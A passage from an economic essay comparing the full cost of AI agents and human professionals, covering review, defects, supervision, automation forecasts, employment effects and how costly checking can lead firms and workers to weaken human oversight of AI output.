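Much of the set-up cost can be labour. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), agents ran on a small local computer, where electricity was the smallest cost and unrecorded human work was the largest. Someone had to write and calibrate a checking script for each new type of task and prevent one run from reading another's answers. If this took the professional 20 hours, it would cost $3,000. That adds $30 per task over 100 tasks, which pushes the agent's total above $600, but only $3 per task over 1,000 tasks.

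Published cost models tend to leave out at least one of these terms. *ACEM* (2026), a model for estimating the cost of software projects that use agents, calculates the cost of review by multiplying the number of reviews by their length and the reviewer's hourly cost. It adds the chance of rejection times the cost of rework, but has no separate term for planning. The GDPval estimate includes no cost for providing complete instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

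### The same items for a person

An employer often pays for reviews, instructions and mistakes when a person does the work too. In financial audits, for example, senior auditors review the work of less experienced staff, as *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) describes. Suppose the professional's work gets one $162 review and half an hour of specification and supervision, and has a 5% chance of containing a $1,200 error afterwards:

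| Item | Agent | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task, including retries | $31 | $600 |
| Reviews | $282 | $162 |
| Escaped defects | $209 | $60 |
| Specifying and supervising | $75 | $75 |
| Full cost | $597 | $897 |

The agent now costs 67% of what the professional costs, instead of 99%. Comparing the agent's full cost with a wage alone overstates its relative cost, while comparing only its attempt cost with a wage understates it.

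Some of the literature compares the cost of using AI with a person's wage alone, leaving out the cost of checking the person's work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a theoretical model, treats work done without AI as needing no checking. The GDPval calculation also leaves out reviews of people's work. An expert's work on a GDPval task cost $361 on average, and a review cost $86. Retrying GPT-5 until its work was satisfactory would cost about $222, or 62% of the cost of the expert's work. If the expert's work also needed an $86 review, the figure would be 50%.

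#### How much review people's work gets

Reviewing a colleague's work may take much less than 65 minutes. Sadowski et al. (2018) tracked how Google's developers used their reviewing software over five weeks in 2016. The developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing other people's changes, about 8% of a 40-hour week. More than 80% of changes needed at most one round of corrections.

If a review cost 8% of the professional's $600, or $48, the professional's full cost would fall to $783, and the agent's $597 would be 76% of that. But if a $48 review worked equally well on the agent's output, the agent's cost would fall to $399, or 51% of the professional's. The comparison depends partly on whether an agent's work needs a closer look than a trusted colleague's. It probably does when the reviewer knows the colleague's habits but not the agent's.

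If the professional needs ten minutes of instructions rather than thirty, their full cost is $847 and the agent's is 70% of that.

#### How often people make mistakes

The assumed 5% error rate may be too low for some kinds of work. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) collects studies of human error. Large sets of code inspections found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines, and people building spreadsheets in laboratory studies made errors in 3.9% of cells. At that rate, a result that depends on 25 cells would have a 63% chance of at least one error. Intensive audits of 85 spreadsheets in real use found errors in 94%.

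Many of those errors were probably too small to matter to a client, and firms may have commissioned audits of the spreadsheets that worried them most. But people can also get a large share of important answers wrong. In the consulting experiment that Lijo reanalysed, 15.5% of the consultants working without AI gave a wrong answer. At that error rate, the professional's full cost would be $1,023, and the agent would cost 58% as much.

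Panko's evidence also suggests that the invented reviewer catches too many errors. In experiments, people inspecting code alone found 20% to 40% of the errors, and people inspecting spreadsheets found about 60%. If the reviewer misses 40% of the agent's bad outputs instead of 20%, and twice as many of the professional's errors as before, the agent's full cost rises to $697 and the professional's to $957. The agent's cost rises from 67% to 73% of the professional's because the agent produces more bad outputs for the reviewer to miss.

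People also fail to finish tasks. An appendix by Kwa and colleagues counts about 460 attempts by professionals, rather than the 558 mentioned earlier, and not all of the excluded runs were failures. On that count, professionals succeeded at least 62% of the time. If an employer paid for failed attempts at the same rate, the professional's cost per success would rise from $600 to as much as $965. An employee who knows the system would presumably fail less often.

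#### Benefits, hiring and idle time

An employee costs more than their wage. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), US civilian workers earned an average of $33.85 per hour worked in June 2026, and their benefits cost employers another $15.61, equal to 46% of their wages.

A contractor's rate of $150 an hour would normally cover such costs. If $150 were only a wage, benefits in the same proportion would add $69 an hour. That would raise the cost of both options, since each accepted task takes 143 minutes of human time with the agent and 335 minutes with the professional. The totals would be $761 with the agent and $1,283 with the professional, and the agent's cost would fall from 67% to 59% of the professional's.

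Hiring staff, managing them and paying them for idle time would have a similar effect. These costs make each hour of useful human work more expensive, so they favour whichever option uses fewer human hours.

### A favourable case

Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of attempts, and automated tests plus a brief look by the professional replace the long review. This check costs $17, which might be $2 for the tests and $15 for six minutes of the professional's time. AI checks can cost less. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), 270 reviews of code changes cost $23.30 in total with a Claude Opus model, or about nine cents each, and $1.23 with a Claude Haiku model.

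If the check still accepts 95% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, it accepts 87.5% of attempts, and 2.3% of the accepted outputs are defective. With the same defect and supervision costs as before, the full cost is

$35 / 0.875 + 2.3% × $1,200 + $75 = $142,

or 24% of $600. The professional's full cost with the same cheap check would be $752, and the agent would cost 19% of that.

The weakest assumption is that six minutes of checking and some tests catch as many bad outputs as a 65-minute review. But it has little effect on the full cost here, because the agent produces few bad outputs. If the check missed a third of them instead of a fifth, the full cost would rise only to $159.

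The cost per success in this case is $20, or 3% of the professional's fee. The full cost is seven times as high, but the agent is still clearly cheaper.

Tasks in the same department can differ greatly in how well they suit an agent. In *FinancialAuditBench*, agents passed a strict test on an average of 68% of accounts payable workpapers, but only 4% of accounts receivable workpapers. With the invented reviewer, about 9% of accepted outputs would be defective at a 68% success rate, and more than 80% would be defective at a 4% success rate.

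### An unfavourable case

Now suppose that the agent succeeds half the time, as in the original example, but an error costs $12,000, as it might in a contract or a safety calculation. There are no automated tests. A review takes 130 minutes and costs $324, and still lets through 20% of bad outputs. The full cost is

$342 / 0.575 + 17.4% × $12,000 + $75 = $2,757.

The professional's full cost also rises, to $1,599, because reviews and errors cost more. The agent's full cost is 72% higher than the professional's, even though its cost per success is still $36.

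The table gives the saving per accepted task from halving each input while leaving the others unchanged:

| Input halved | Original example ($597) | Favourable case ($142) | Unfavourable case ($2,757) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt cost | $16 | $10 | $16 |
| Cost of each check | $141 | $10 | $282 |
| Agent's failure rate | $207 | $16 | $1,446 |
| Share of bad outputs accepted | $65 | $13 | $887 |
| Cost of an escaped defect | $104 | $14 | $1,043 |
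| Supervision | $38 | $38 | $38 |

In the original example and the unfavourable case, the failure rate matters most, because each failure requires another review and gives the reviewer another chance to accept bad work. Halving the failure rate in the unfavourable case lowers the agent's cost to $1,310, below the professional's. In the favourable case, supervision makes up more than half of the total cost, so a shorter way to brief the agent would help most.

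#### When cheaper attempts hardly matter

Cutting the price of an attempt tenfold would save 13% of the full cost in the favourable case, 5% in the original example and 1% in the unfavourable case. A projection for nuclear licensing gives a similar result. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) estimates the cost of answering a regulator's questions with the help of agents. For the most novel questions, it puts computing at $400 and the remaining human labour at $27,000. A tenfold cut in the price of computing would save $360, or 1.3% of the total.

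Cheaper computing helps more if the employer spends the savings on a more reliable agent. In the original example, it would be worth paying up to about $176 per attempt, nearly ten times the current price, for an agent that failed half as often.

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by simulating software teams. Herbold searched for the cheapest team in each of 432 scenarios, counting the cost of developers, agents and bugs that reach users. He then compared these teams with teams that used no agents, leaving out scenarios where people alone could not keep up with the required pace. Mixed teams were cheaper in 98.8% of comparisons with the most capable agents and 55.6% with the least capable. Making the least capable agents about 33 times as expensive lowered their share only to 44.4%.

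Escaped bugs were the largest cost in the simulation, and on average the cheapest teams spent 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs.

The 98.8% depends heavily on Herbold's assumption that the most capable agents introduce 3 bugs per 100 features and human developers introduce 8 to 20. The agents' rate comes from scores on SWE-bench Verified, and METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed that benchmark's tests. Herbold acknowledges that the estimates are optimistic. The simulation therefore provides weaker evidence that agents are cheaper than that capability matters more than price.

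### What the agent's cost doesn't show

In the comparison so far, a finished task has the same value no matter who does it or when it arrives. Even the full cost therefore leaves out some advantages of agents.

#### Speed

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* found that agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed. At that rate, an attempt at the invented task would take about 28 minutes, but the employer also has to wait for the supervision and an average of 1.74 reviews. The whole process would take about 3 hours 10 minutes, compared with 5 hours 35 minutes for the professional, so the wait would fall by 43% rather than 88%.

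The time saved can still be worth far more than the difference in cost. Herbold cites a survey in which small and mid-sized businesses commonly put the cost of an hour's downtime at around $25,000. If the task were repairing such an outage, finishing 2 hours 23 minutes sooner would save about $60,000. A bad repair could wipe out that saving, so speed is most valuable when someone can also test the repair quickly.

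#### Parallel and round-the-clock work

Erol and colleagues note that when time matters more than money, it can make sense to have an agent generate several answers in parallel and take a vote. In the invented example, starting four attempts together would cost about $40 more in computing and save roughly 20 minutes of waiting for retries, but the reviewer would still need about two hours. If a reliable test replaced the reviewer, the employer could have a good output within half an hour most of the time.

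Agents can also work at night. Herbold estimates that one agent could implement 178 features in a 40-hour week. Running continuously, it could implement about 750, but a firm would benefit only if it could check and use them all. On a smaller scale, a worker could start an attempt in the evening and review it the next morning, so that nobody waits for the agent.

People can divide up work and take night shifts too, but a firm has to find and pay them. An agent costs almost nothing between tasks, which is useful when demand is irregular. In Herbold's simulation, a team of up to ten senior developers could deliver at most 310 features a week, while mixed teams could keep up with 1,000. The 1,000 figure is deliberately unrealistic, but it illustrates a kind of project that has no human price to compare with the agent's.

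#### Tasks nobody would have paid for

Suppose a task is worth $300 to an employer. The employer wouldn't pay a professional $600 to do it, so without an agent the task goes undone. In the favourable case, the agent does it for $142, a net gain of $158. The cost ratio of 24% doesn't measure that gain, because the employer would never have spent the $600.

Checking every invoice instead of a sample, or trying ten designs before choosing one, could be such a task. Demirer and colleagues found that people worked on about 50% more projects after adopting AI tools, which fits this pattern, although the additional projects weren't necessarily useful. At the original example's full cost of $597, the agent wouldn't be worth using on a $300 task either, so whether agents open up much new work depends on the full cost rather than the $36.

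### When cost per success is a fair guide

Cost per success is close to the full cost when checking costs almost nothing, failures do no harm, the instructions already exist and the success rate applies to each task. Searching for a faster version of well-tested software can come close to meeting these conditions, because a program can measure the speed and reject versions that give wrong results. If set-up costs $3,000 and the firm runs 10,000 such tasks, set-up adds only 30 cents per task to the agent's $36.

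An employer choosing between an agent and a person needs to know which is cheaper, not the exact ratio. Comparing cost per success with the professional's bare $600 gives the right answer as long as the missing costs are smaller than the apparent saving. In the favourable case, the missing costs are $122 and the apparent saving is $580. In the original example, the missing costs are $561 and the apparent saving is $564, so the answer could change if one review ran a few minutes over.

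Cost per success is also a fair way to compare two agents that succeed equally often on the same tasks, if their failures are equally easy to detect and equally harmful. It can mislead when their success rates differ. An agent that cost $90 per attempt and succeeded 75% of the time would cost $120 per success, more than three times as much as the invented agent. But with the original example's other costs, its full cost would be $484, which is $113 less than the invented agent's.

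## What the missing costs mean for forecasts of automation

The 2026 reply to Ord concludes from the 3% figure that cost will not hold automation back. If agents are that cheap on the work they can do, automation should arrive roughly when METR's trend in time horizons implies. But the 3% covers only computing costs. An employer may also pay people by the hour to check the work, and cheaper computing doesn't reduce that cost. The cost of checking affects when an agent becomes cheaper than a person and how much cheaper it can get.

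### How review limits the saving

Suppose that the computing for one attempt costs a fraction k of what a person would charge for the task, that a review takes a fraction r of the person's time, and that attempts succeed with probability p. If the check is perfect and the agent retries after every failure, the agent's cost as a share of the human cost is

(k + r) / p.

In the invented example, k is 3%, r is 27% and p is 50%, so the ratio is 60%. If computing were free, the ratio would still be 27% / 50% = 54%.

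A higher success rate lowers this floor. For the four-hour task, with free computing and a constant failure rate, it changes with the agent's horizon like this:

| Agent's 50% horizon | Success rate on the task | Lowest possible cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50% | 54% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 38% |
| 16 hours | 84% | 32% |
| 32 hours | 92% | 29% |

Two doublings of the horizon remove most of the cost of reviewing failures. The ratio then levels off near 27% for as long as a person spends 65 minutes on every output.

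Success rates can rise enough within a year to change whether agents could save money. OpenAI's agents finished 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in March 2026 and 46% in October. If reviewing those tasks took 27% of the time needed to do them, the floor on cost per success would have fallen from 117% to 59% of the cost of doing the work by hand. In March, checking every attempt would have cost more than doing the work by hand, even with free computing. The 27% comes from office work, so the 117% and 59% are only a rough guide to AI research.

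The review adds a fairly short delay before an agent breaks even with a person. If checking is free and the failure rate is constant, the invented agent costs as much as the professional on tasks about five times as long as its horizon. With the review, they cost the same on tasks 1.7 times as long as its horizon. To break even on a task of a given length, the agent therefore needs a horizon 2.9 times as long as it would with free checking, or about 1.5 doublings. That takes six months if horizons double every four months, which is close to METR's recent estimate, or 11 months if they double every seven. With the declining failure rate (κ = 0.7), the delay is 2.2 doublings, or nine to 15 months.

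The forum model of agent costs suggests something similar for longer work. If computing is free, review takes 20% of the human time and the failure rate declines, an agent needs a 12-hour horizon to break even on a 40-hour task and a 48-hour horizon on a 160-hour task. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, and two more doublings, to 48 hours, would take eight months at the recent pace. METR's tasks can't confirm horizons that long, and nobody knows whether a person could properly check a month's work in 32 hours.

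Few firms would reorganise a department to save 5%, so an agent would have to do much better than break even. If a review took 27% of the human time, a firm could not cut the cost of the invented task by three-quarters, however much the agent's success rate or price improved.

### Waiting for an agent that needs no review

An employer could instead wait until the agent is reliable enough to use unchecked. The two failure curves give an idea of how long that might take. With a constant failure rate, the success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/T), where T is the 50% horizon. Setting this equal to a required success rate x gives

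t / T = log₂(1/x).

For x = 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.0145, so the 99% horizon is 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon. The horizon has to double 6.1 times to make up a factor of 69. With a declining failure rate, the number of doublings is the constant-rate figure divided by κ, or 8.7 when κ is 0.7. The months in the table assume that horizons double every four months:

| Required success rate | Doublings, constant rate | Months | Doublings, declining rate | Months |
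|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 7 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 11 | 3.9 | 16 |
| 95% | 3.8 | 15 | 5.4 | 21 |
| 99% | 6.1 | 24 | 8.7 | 35 |

If horizons doubled every seven months, 99% reliability would take 43 months with a constant failure rate and 61 months with a declining one.

The declining failure rate gives the longer delay, even though it made long tasks cheaper to retry, because it concentrates failures at the start of a task. An agent that gets through the start will probably keep working for a long time without failing, but even a very short task includes the riskiest part. An agent with a four-hour horizon would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to three and a half minutes under the constant rate, but only on tasks of up to about 34 seconds under the declining one.

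These delays illustrate how much the required reliability matters, but they are a poor basis for predicting dates. They depend on a part of each curve that is very hard to measure, because telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% one takes hundreds of runs and a test with almost no errors. Fithian also found that short tasks were harder for AI systems than either curve predicts. Finally, the calculation assumes that the 99% horizon grows at the same pace as the 50% horizon, but it might grow faster if developers worked specifically on rare failures.

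The 99% requirement is also just one possible choice. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are defective, because each escaped defect wastes ten hours. If a defect wasted only one hour, the threshold would be 10%. A 90% success rate would then be enough to skip checking, and the wait would be 11 months instead of 24.

Some employers don't have to wait. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so an employer who could recognise such tasks could already have skipped reviewing them. People can also stay involved while the agent works. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, a study of how people use the Claude models, Anthropic found that success in chat conversations declined slowly as tasks got longer. A straight line fitted to the data reached 50% success for tasks of about 19 hours, far beyond the horizons of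 agents working alone at the time. Users can correct the model after each step, which probably helps. They also choose which tasks to bring, so the 19-hour figure doesn't apply to all their work.

### How far cheaper computing helps

Computing costs would delay automation only briefly, even where they are high at first. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten per year, based on benchmark results and archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. That figure covers the models that offered the best value. Across all models, prices fell roughly half as fast. The evidence for software engineering is limited to 21 prices, compared with 138 for graduate-level science questions.

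Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall in price per year to better algorithms, and the rest of the decline to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Price cuts that come from competition can't continue indefinitely, because sellers eventually have no profit left to give up.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes the same argument in response to Ord, whose figures covered only models that were the best available at release. Reaching 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took about 43 million tokens with o4-mini in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. At the fastest rate Epoch AI considers, a task that cost $50,000 when it first became possible would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI cautions that small, cheap models may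 do better on benchmarks than in real use, and that very small ones may never make good agents.

At these rates, if the computing for a task first cost three times a person's fee, it would match that fee within six to eight months. But the price of running the newest models has been rising by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, because they are larger and generate more text. Someone who always buys the best model can therefore see their bills rise while the abilities of last year's models get cheaper.

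Cheaper computing does little for an employer whose main cost is review. On a 24-hour task with a constant failure rate, the hypothetical agent needs 64 attempts. A tenfold price cut would lower the computing cost from $6,912 to $691, but reviewing all 64 attempts would still cost about $62,000.

The more important reply is that computing is cheap enough for AI to do the checking. The AI reviewer from the section on checking rejects 70% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones. A person then checks only 60 of every 100 attempts, and 45 of those are good. If the person's check is perfect, the floor falls from 54% to 36% (60 × 27% / 45). A flawless AI reviewer would lower it to 27%.

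The cost can fall below 27% only if the person reviews faster or skips some outputs. If the person checked only one in ten of the outputs that the AI reviewer accepted, review would cost about 3% of the human fee per output, but 23% of the outputs used would be defective. The minimum cost therefore depends on how many defects an employer will accept, and it falls as AI reviewers improve.

### From tasks to productivity growth

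Economists often estimate AI's effect on productivity by adding up its effects on separate tasks. The gain to the whole economy is roughly the affected tasks' share of all costs multiplied by the proportion saved on them. Suppose agents could do tasks that make up 5% of all costs. If we use the invented agent's cost per success, which is 6% of the human cost, the gain would be 4.7%. If we use its cost per accepted output, which is 60% of the human cost, the gain would be 2%. If agents and people both need review and supervision and both make errors, the agent's cost is 67% of the human cost and the gain is 1.7%.

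Published estimates differ by more than that. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. Over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate implies a total gain of under 1%, and theirs implies about 7%.

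Anthropic's January report includes an estimate that tries to allow for unreliable output. It starts from the time savings on tasks in a million Claude conversations and a million requests that firms' software sent to the models through an interface called the API. If everyone used AI in this way, US labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade. Anthropic then multiplied the time saved on each task by the success rate. In a further step, it treated the tasks within each job as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so that tasks without AI hold back the rest:

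| Extra productivity growth per year | Claude conversations | API |
|---|---|---|
| Time savings only | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Adjusted for success | 1.2 points | 1.0 points |
| Adjusted for success, with tasks as complements | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |

Multiplying the estimated time savings by the success rate removes the savings from failed attempts, but it doesn't subtract the time needed to find out which attempts failed. Suppose an agent saves a worker four hours when it succeeds, which is half the time. Multiplying by the success rate gives an average saving of two hours. If the worker also spends 65 minutes reviewing each attempt and does the failed tasks by hand, the average saving is 55 minutes.

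On the other hand, the usage data predate Claude Opus 4.5, and success rates have risen since. The result also depends heavily on which tasks are included. The 1.8-point estimate covers tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the sample. When Anthropic lowered the minimum to 15, the estimate rose to about 5 points. The number of tasks people use AI for could therefore matter more than the amount of checking each task needs.

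### Weak links

The assumption that tasks are complements comes from the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 and which is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, a product's quality is the quality of every step multiplied together. If a product needs ten steps and workers get each one right 99% of the time, 90% of the products are good. If an agent takes over one step and gets it right only 90% of the time, the share of good products falls to 82%, and most of the lost value is work that people did correctly on the other steps. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that most real jobs are like this, since a program that only partly works may be useless.

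An agent that is less reliable than a person can still be worth using for a single step, because automating one task gives the worker more time for the others, as Gans and Goldfarb point out in *O-Ring Automation*. Suppose that a worker divides eight hours between two tasks, that the quality of each equals the hours spent on it, and that the value of the output is the product of the two qualities. Without a machine, the best result is 4 × 4 = 16. If a machine does one task with quality m, the worker can spend all eight hours on the other, and the output is worth 8m. The machine is therefore worth using if m is above 2, which is half the quality the worker achieved on that task.

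Checking raises that threshold. If the worker must spend two hours checking the machine's part, the output is worth 6m, and m must be above 2.7. Even then, a machine that is clearly worse than the worker can be worth using. The worker also remains essential, and each hour of their time may become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb argue that forecasts that add up a job's exposed tasks one at a time therefore overstate how many workers AI will displace. Their argument no longer applies once machines can do every task in the job.

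Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They combine the outputs of all tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, into total output Y with the formula

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below one, total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task, even if every other task becomes infinitely productive. With σ at 0.5 and other tasks unchanged, an unlimited supply of something that accounts for 2% of output would raise total output by only about 2%.

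According to Jones and Tonetti's analysis of US data since 1950, automation has raised productivity mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Firms switch when the two cost about the same, so almost all the gain comes afterwards, as the machines keep improving. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950.

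This suggests that the cost ratio when a firm starts using agents matters less than how much of the cost will keep falling. In the invented example, 90% of the cost per accepted output is a person's time, which cheaper chips don't reduce. If people keep reviewing every output, only part of the task has moved to fast-improving technology, and later gains will be smaller than they were for earlier machines that ran with little checking.

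Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. They call these numbers preliminary. They used a ChatGPT research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated, and they describe this measurement as heroic.

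Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to the importance economists give to weak links. The disagreement is largely about how long those links will last. If AI will soon check work well, checking will slow growth only briefly. But if firms respond to each improvement in agents by giving them harder work that is also harder to check, checking could remain a weak link for decades. We can't settle this with historical data, because earlier machines couldn't check one another's judgement. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

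### Fewer hires and few layoffs

An agent that still needs a person to check its work automates part of a job. That can reduce employment even if no job disappears. In the invented example, each accepted task takes 143 minutes of review and supervision, compared with four hours by hand. A firm that needs 100 such tasks a day would need 50 people without agents and about 30 with them. If cheaper work led its customers to order about 70% more, it would need all 50 again. If orders stayed the same, it could get down to 30 over a few years by not replacing people who leave.

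Evidence from 2026 points more to reduced hiring than to the replacement of whole jobs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reduced hiring came from firms planning to expand with their existing staff, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

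Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that contractors, especially offshore ones, felt the effects first. One reason is that ending a contract is easier than dismissing an employee. Another may be that a firm that sends work abroad has already paid for the specifications and reviews needed to supervise it, and can reuse both with an agent.

Anthropic chose the companies for variety, so the proportions don't apply to the economy as a whole. It also sells the product these companies use. But national data suggest the same conclusion. In a March 2026 paper covered by TechInformed, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, though they found tentative evidence of slower hiring of workers aged 22 to 25. By July, newer data still showed no relative rise in unemployment, according to Fortune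 (2026). McCrory's explanation is that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation, and that complex work still needs people to direct it and catch errors.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) also found no detectable effect on employment when they compared 321 occupations. They estimate that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023 and suggest that firms are keeping the productivity gains. However, the lowest-paid workers account for most of the wage effect, and there is none among top earners. Since people use Claude mainly for well-paid office work, something other than AI may explain part of the effect.

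The clearest evidence on partial automation comes from Anthropic's own staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. They describe human attention as the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports from the same study that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, that the share of sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, and that the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%.

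Other usage data give mixed evidence on whether AI replaces people's work. Anthropic (2026) reported that in conversations about better-paid work, Claude produced more text per turn and users also took more turns, which suggests that AI was adding to people's work rather than replacing it. But people delegate more when they use an agent. The median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained one human instruction. However, the number of instructions doesn't show how carefully anyone read the result.

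Agents are also starting to do the checking. According to Neely, one of the companies in *Working with AI* cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an agent began checking documents against its approval rules. Those reviewers would have applied written rules, which is easier to automate than review that depends on judgement. Forecasts that assume a person will spend a quarter of the task's length on review are already out of date for this kind of rule-based checking.

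## How costly checking can weaken human oversight

When checking still depends on a person's judgement, and that person's time is the largest cost of using agents, a firm can save money by giving agents only short tasks that are easy to check, or by delegating as much as before and checking less.

The forum post that models agent costs predicts that firms will delegate less and that this will leave more time for research on AI safety. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect firms to check less, because a firm that uses unchecked agents keeps the gains while other people share the losses. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School think either could happen. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of their research, managers may delay adopting AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable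 system because it keeps people alert.

### How a worker decides whether to check

The person who decides how carefully to check is often an employee, whose interests differ from the firm's. *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, models this decision. The worker chooses d, the probability of handing a task to the AI, and s, the effort spent checking the result. Let p_w and p_a be the chances that the worker and the AI get the task right, and φ(s) the chance that the worker notices an error by the AI. A worker who notices an error redoes the task by hand. The chance of a correct result is

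(1 − d)p_w + d[p_a + (1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w].

If working by hand costs C_w, running the AI costs C_a and checking costs C_v(s), the expected cost is

(1 − d)C_w + d[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w].

The worker gains from a success, loses from a failure, and chooses d and s to maximize expected gain after costs. The institution usually has more at stake and bears only part of the cost of the worker's effort.

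Both expressions are linear in d, so if delegating a few tasks is worthwhile, delegating all of them is better. The worker therefore does everything by hand, delegates everything and checks it, or delegates everything and checks nothing. A small change in ability can cause an abrupt switch between these options.

In the paper's main example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the institution. Delegating without checking loses the worker 14 × 10% = 1.4 units on average. A worker who is bad at spotting the AI's errors therefore stops working by hand as soon as the effort of doing so exceeds 1.4 units. At that point, the value the institution receives drops from 7.1 units to 4.9.

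A better AI can also leave the institution worse off. Suppose working by hand takes this worker one unit of effort. With the 65% AI, the worker does the task by hand and the institution receives 7.2 units of value. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker's expected loss from failures when delegating is only 0.7 units, so the worker delegates everything without checking it. The institution now gets correct work 70% of the time instead of 75%, and the value falls to 6.2 units. The institution is worse off only while the AI's success rate is between about 68% and 74%. Below that range the worker doesn't delegate, and above it the AI is good enough to make up for the missing checks.

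Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi chose these parameters to make the effects visible, so the numbers don't show how common over-delegation is. When they penalized delegation more heavily as its share rose, the switches became gradual, but some workers still delegated too much. Workers who overestimated the AI delegated more and checked less.

The paper also shows how the model could be applied to real data, using one clinician's diagnoses of 38 patients. Working alone, the clinician agreed with expert radiologists on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases, and the AI did so in 14. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. According to the model, the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors, even though checking took 62% as long as diagnosing a case alone. A difference of two cases is too small to show that the AI made this clinician less accurate, and Huang,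 Xiao and Vishnoi present the exercise as an illustration rather than a test of the model.

### Why people miss rare errors

The model assumes that a worker's chance of noticing an error doesn't depend on how common errors are. Experiments on visual search suggest that people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for targets in images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too.

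*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people could still tell them from other items but wanted more evidence before reporting one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses in its experiment to lapses of attention.

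The effect may be weaker at work than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found it was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, and office reviewers rarely get such feedback. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias.

When errors become rare, fewer can escape review even if the reviewer misses a larger share of them. Suppose, using Wolfe's figures, that a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs. If half are defective and the reviewer misses 7% of the defects, 35 escape. If only 1% are defective, three escape even though the reviewer misses 30%. The number of escaped errors would return to 35 only if the volume of work rose about twelvefold. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) warns of such growth in volume and argues for limiting how much AI output reaches each reviewer.

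### How people review AI output

Spotting a weapon in an X-ray image is different from spotting a false assumption in a report, so studies of people reviewing AI work are more relevant. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect. Participants who missed a hidden defect were often still very confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

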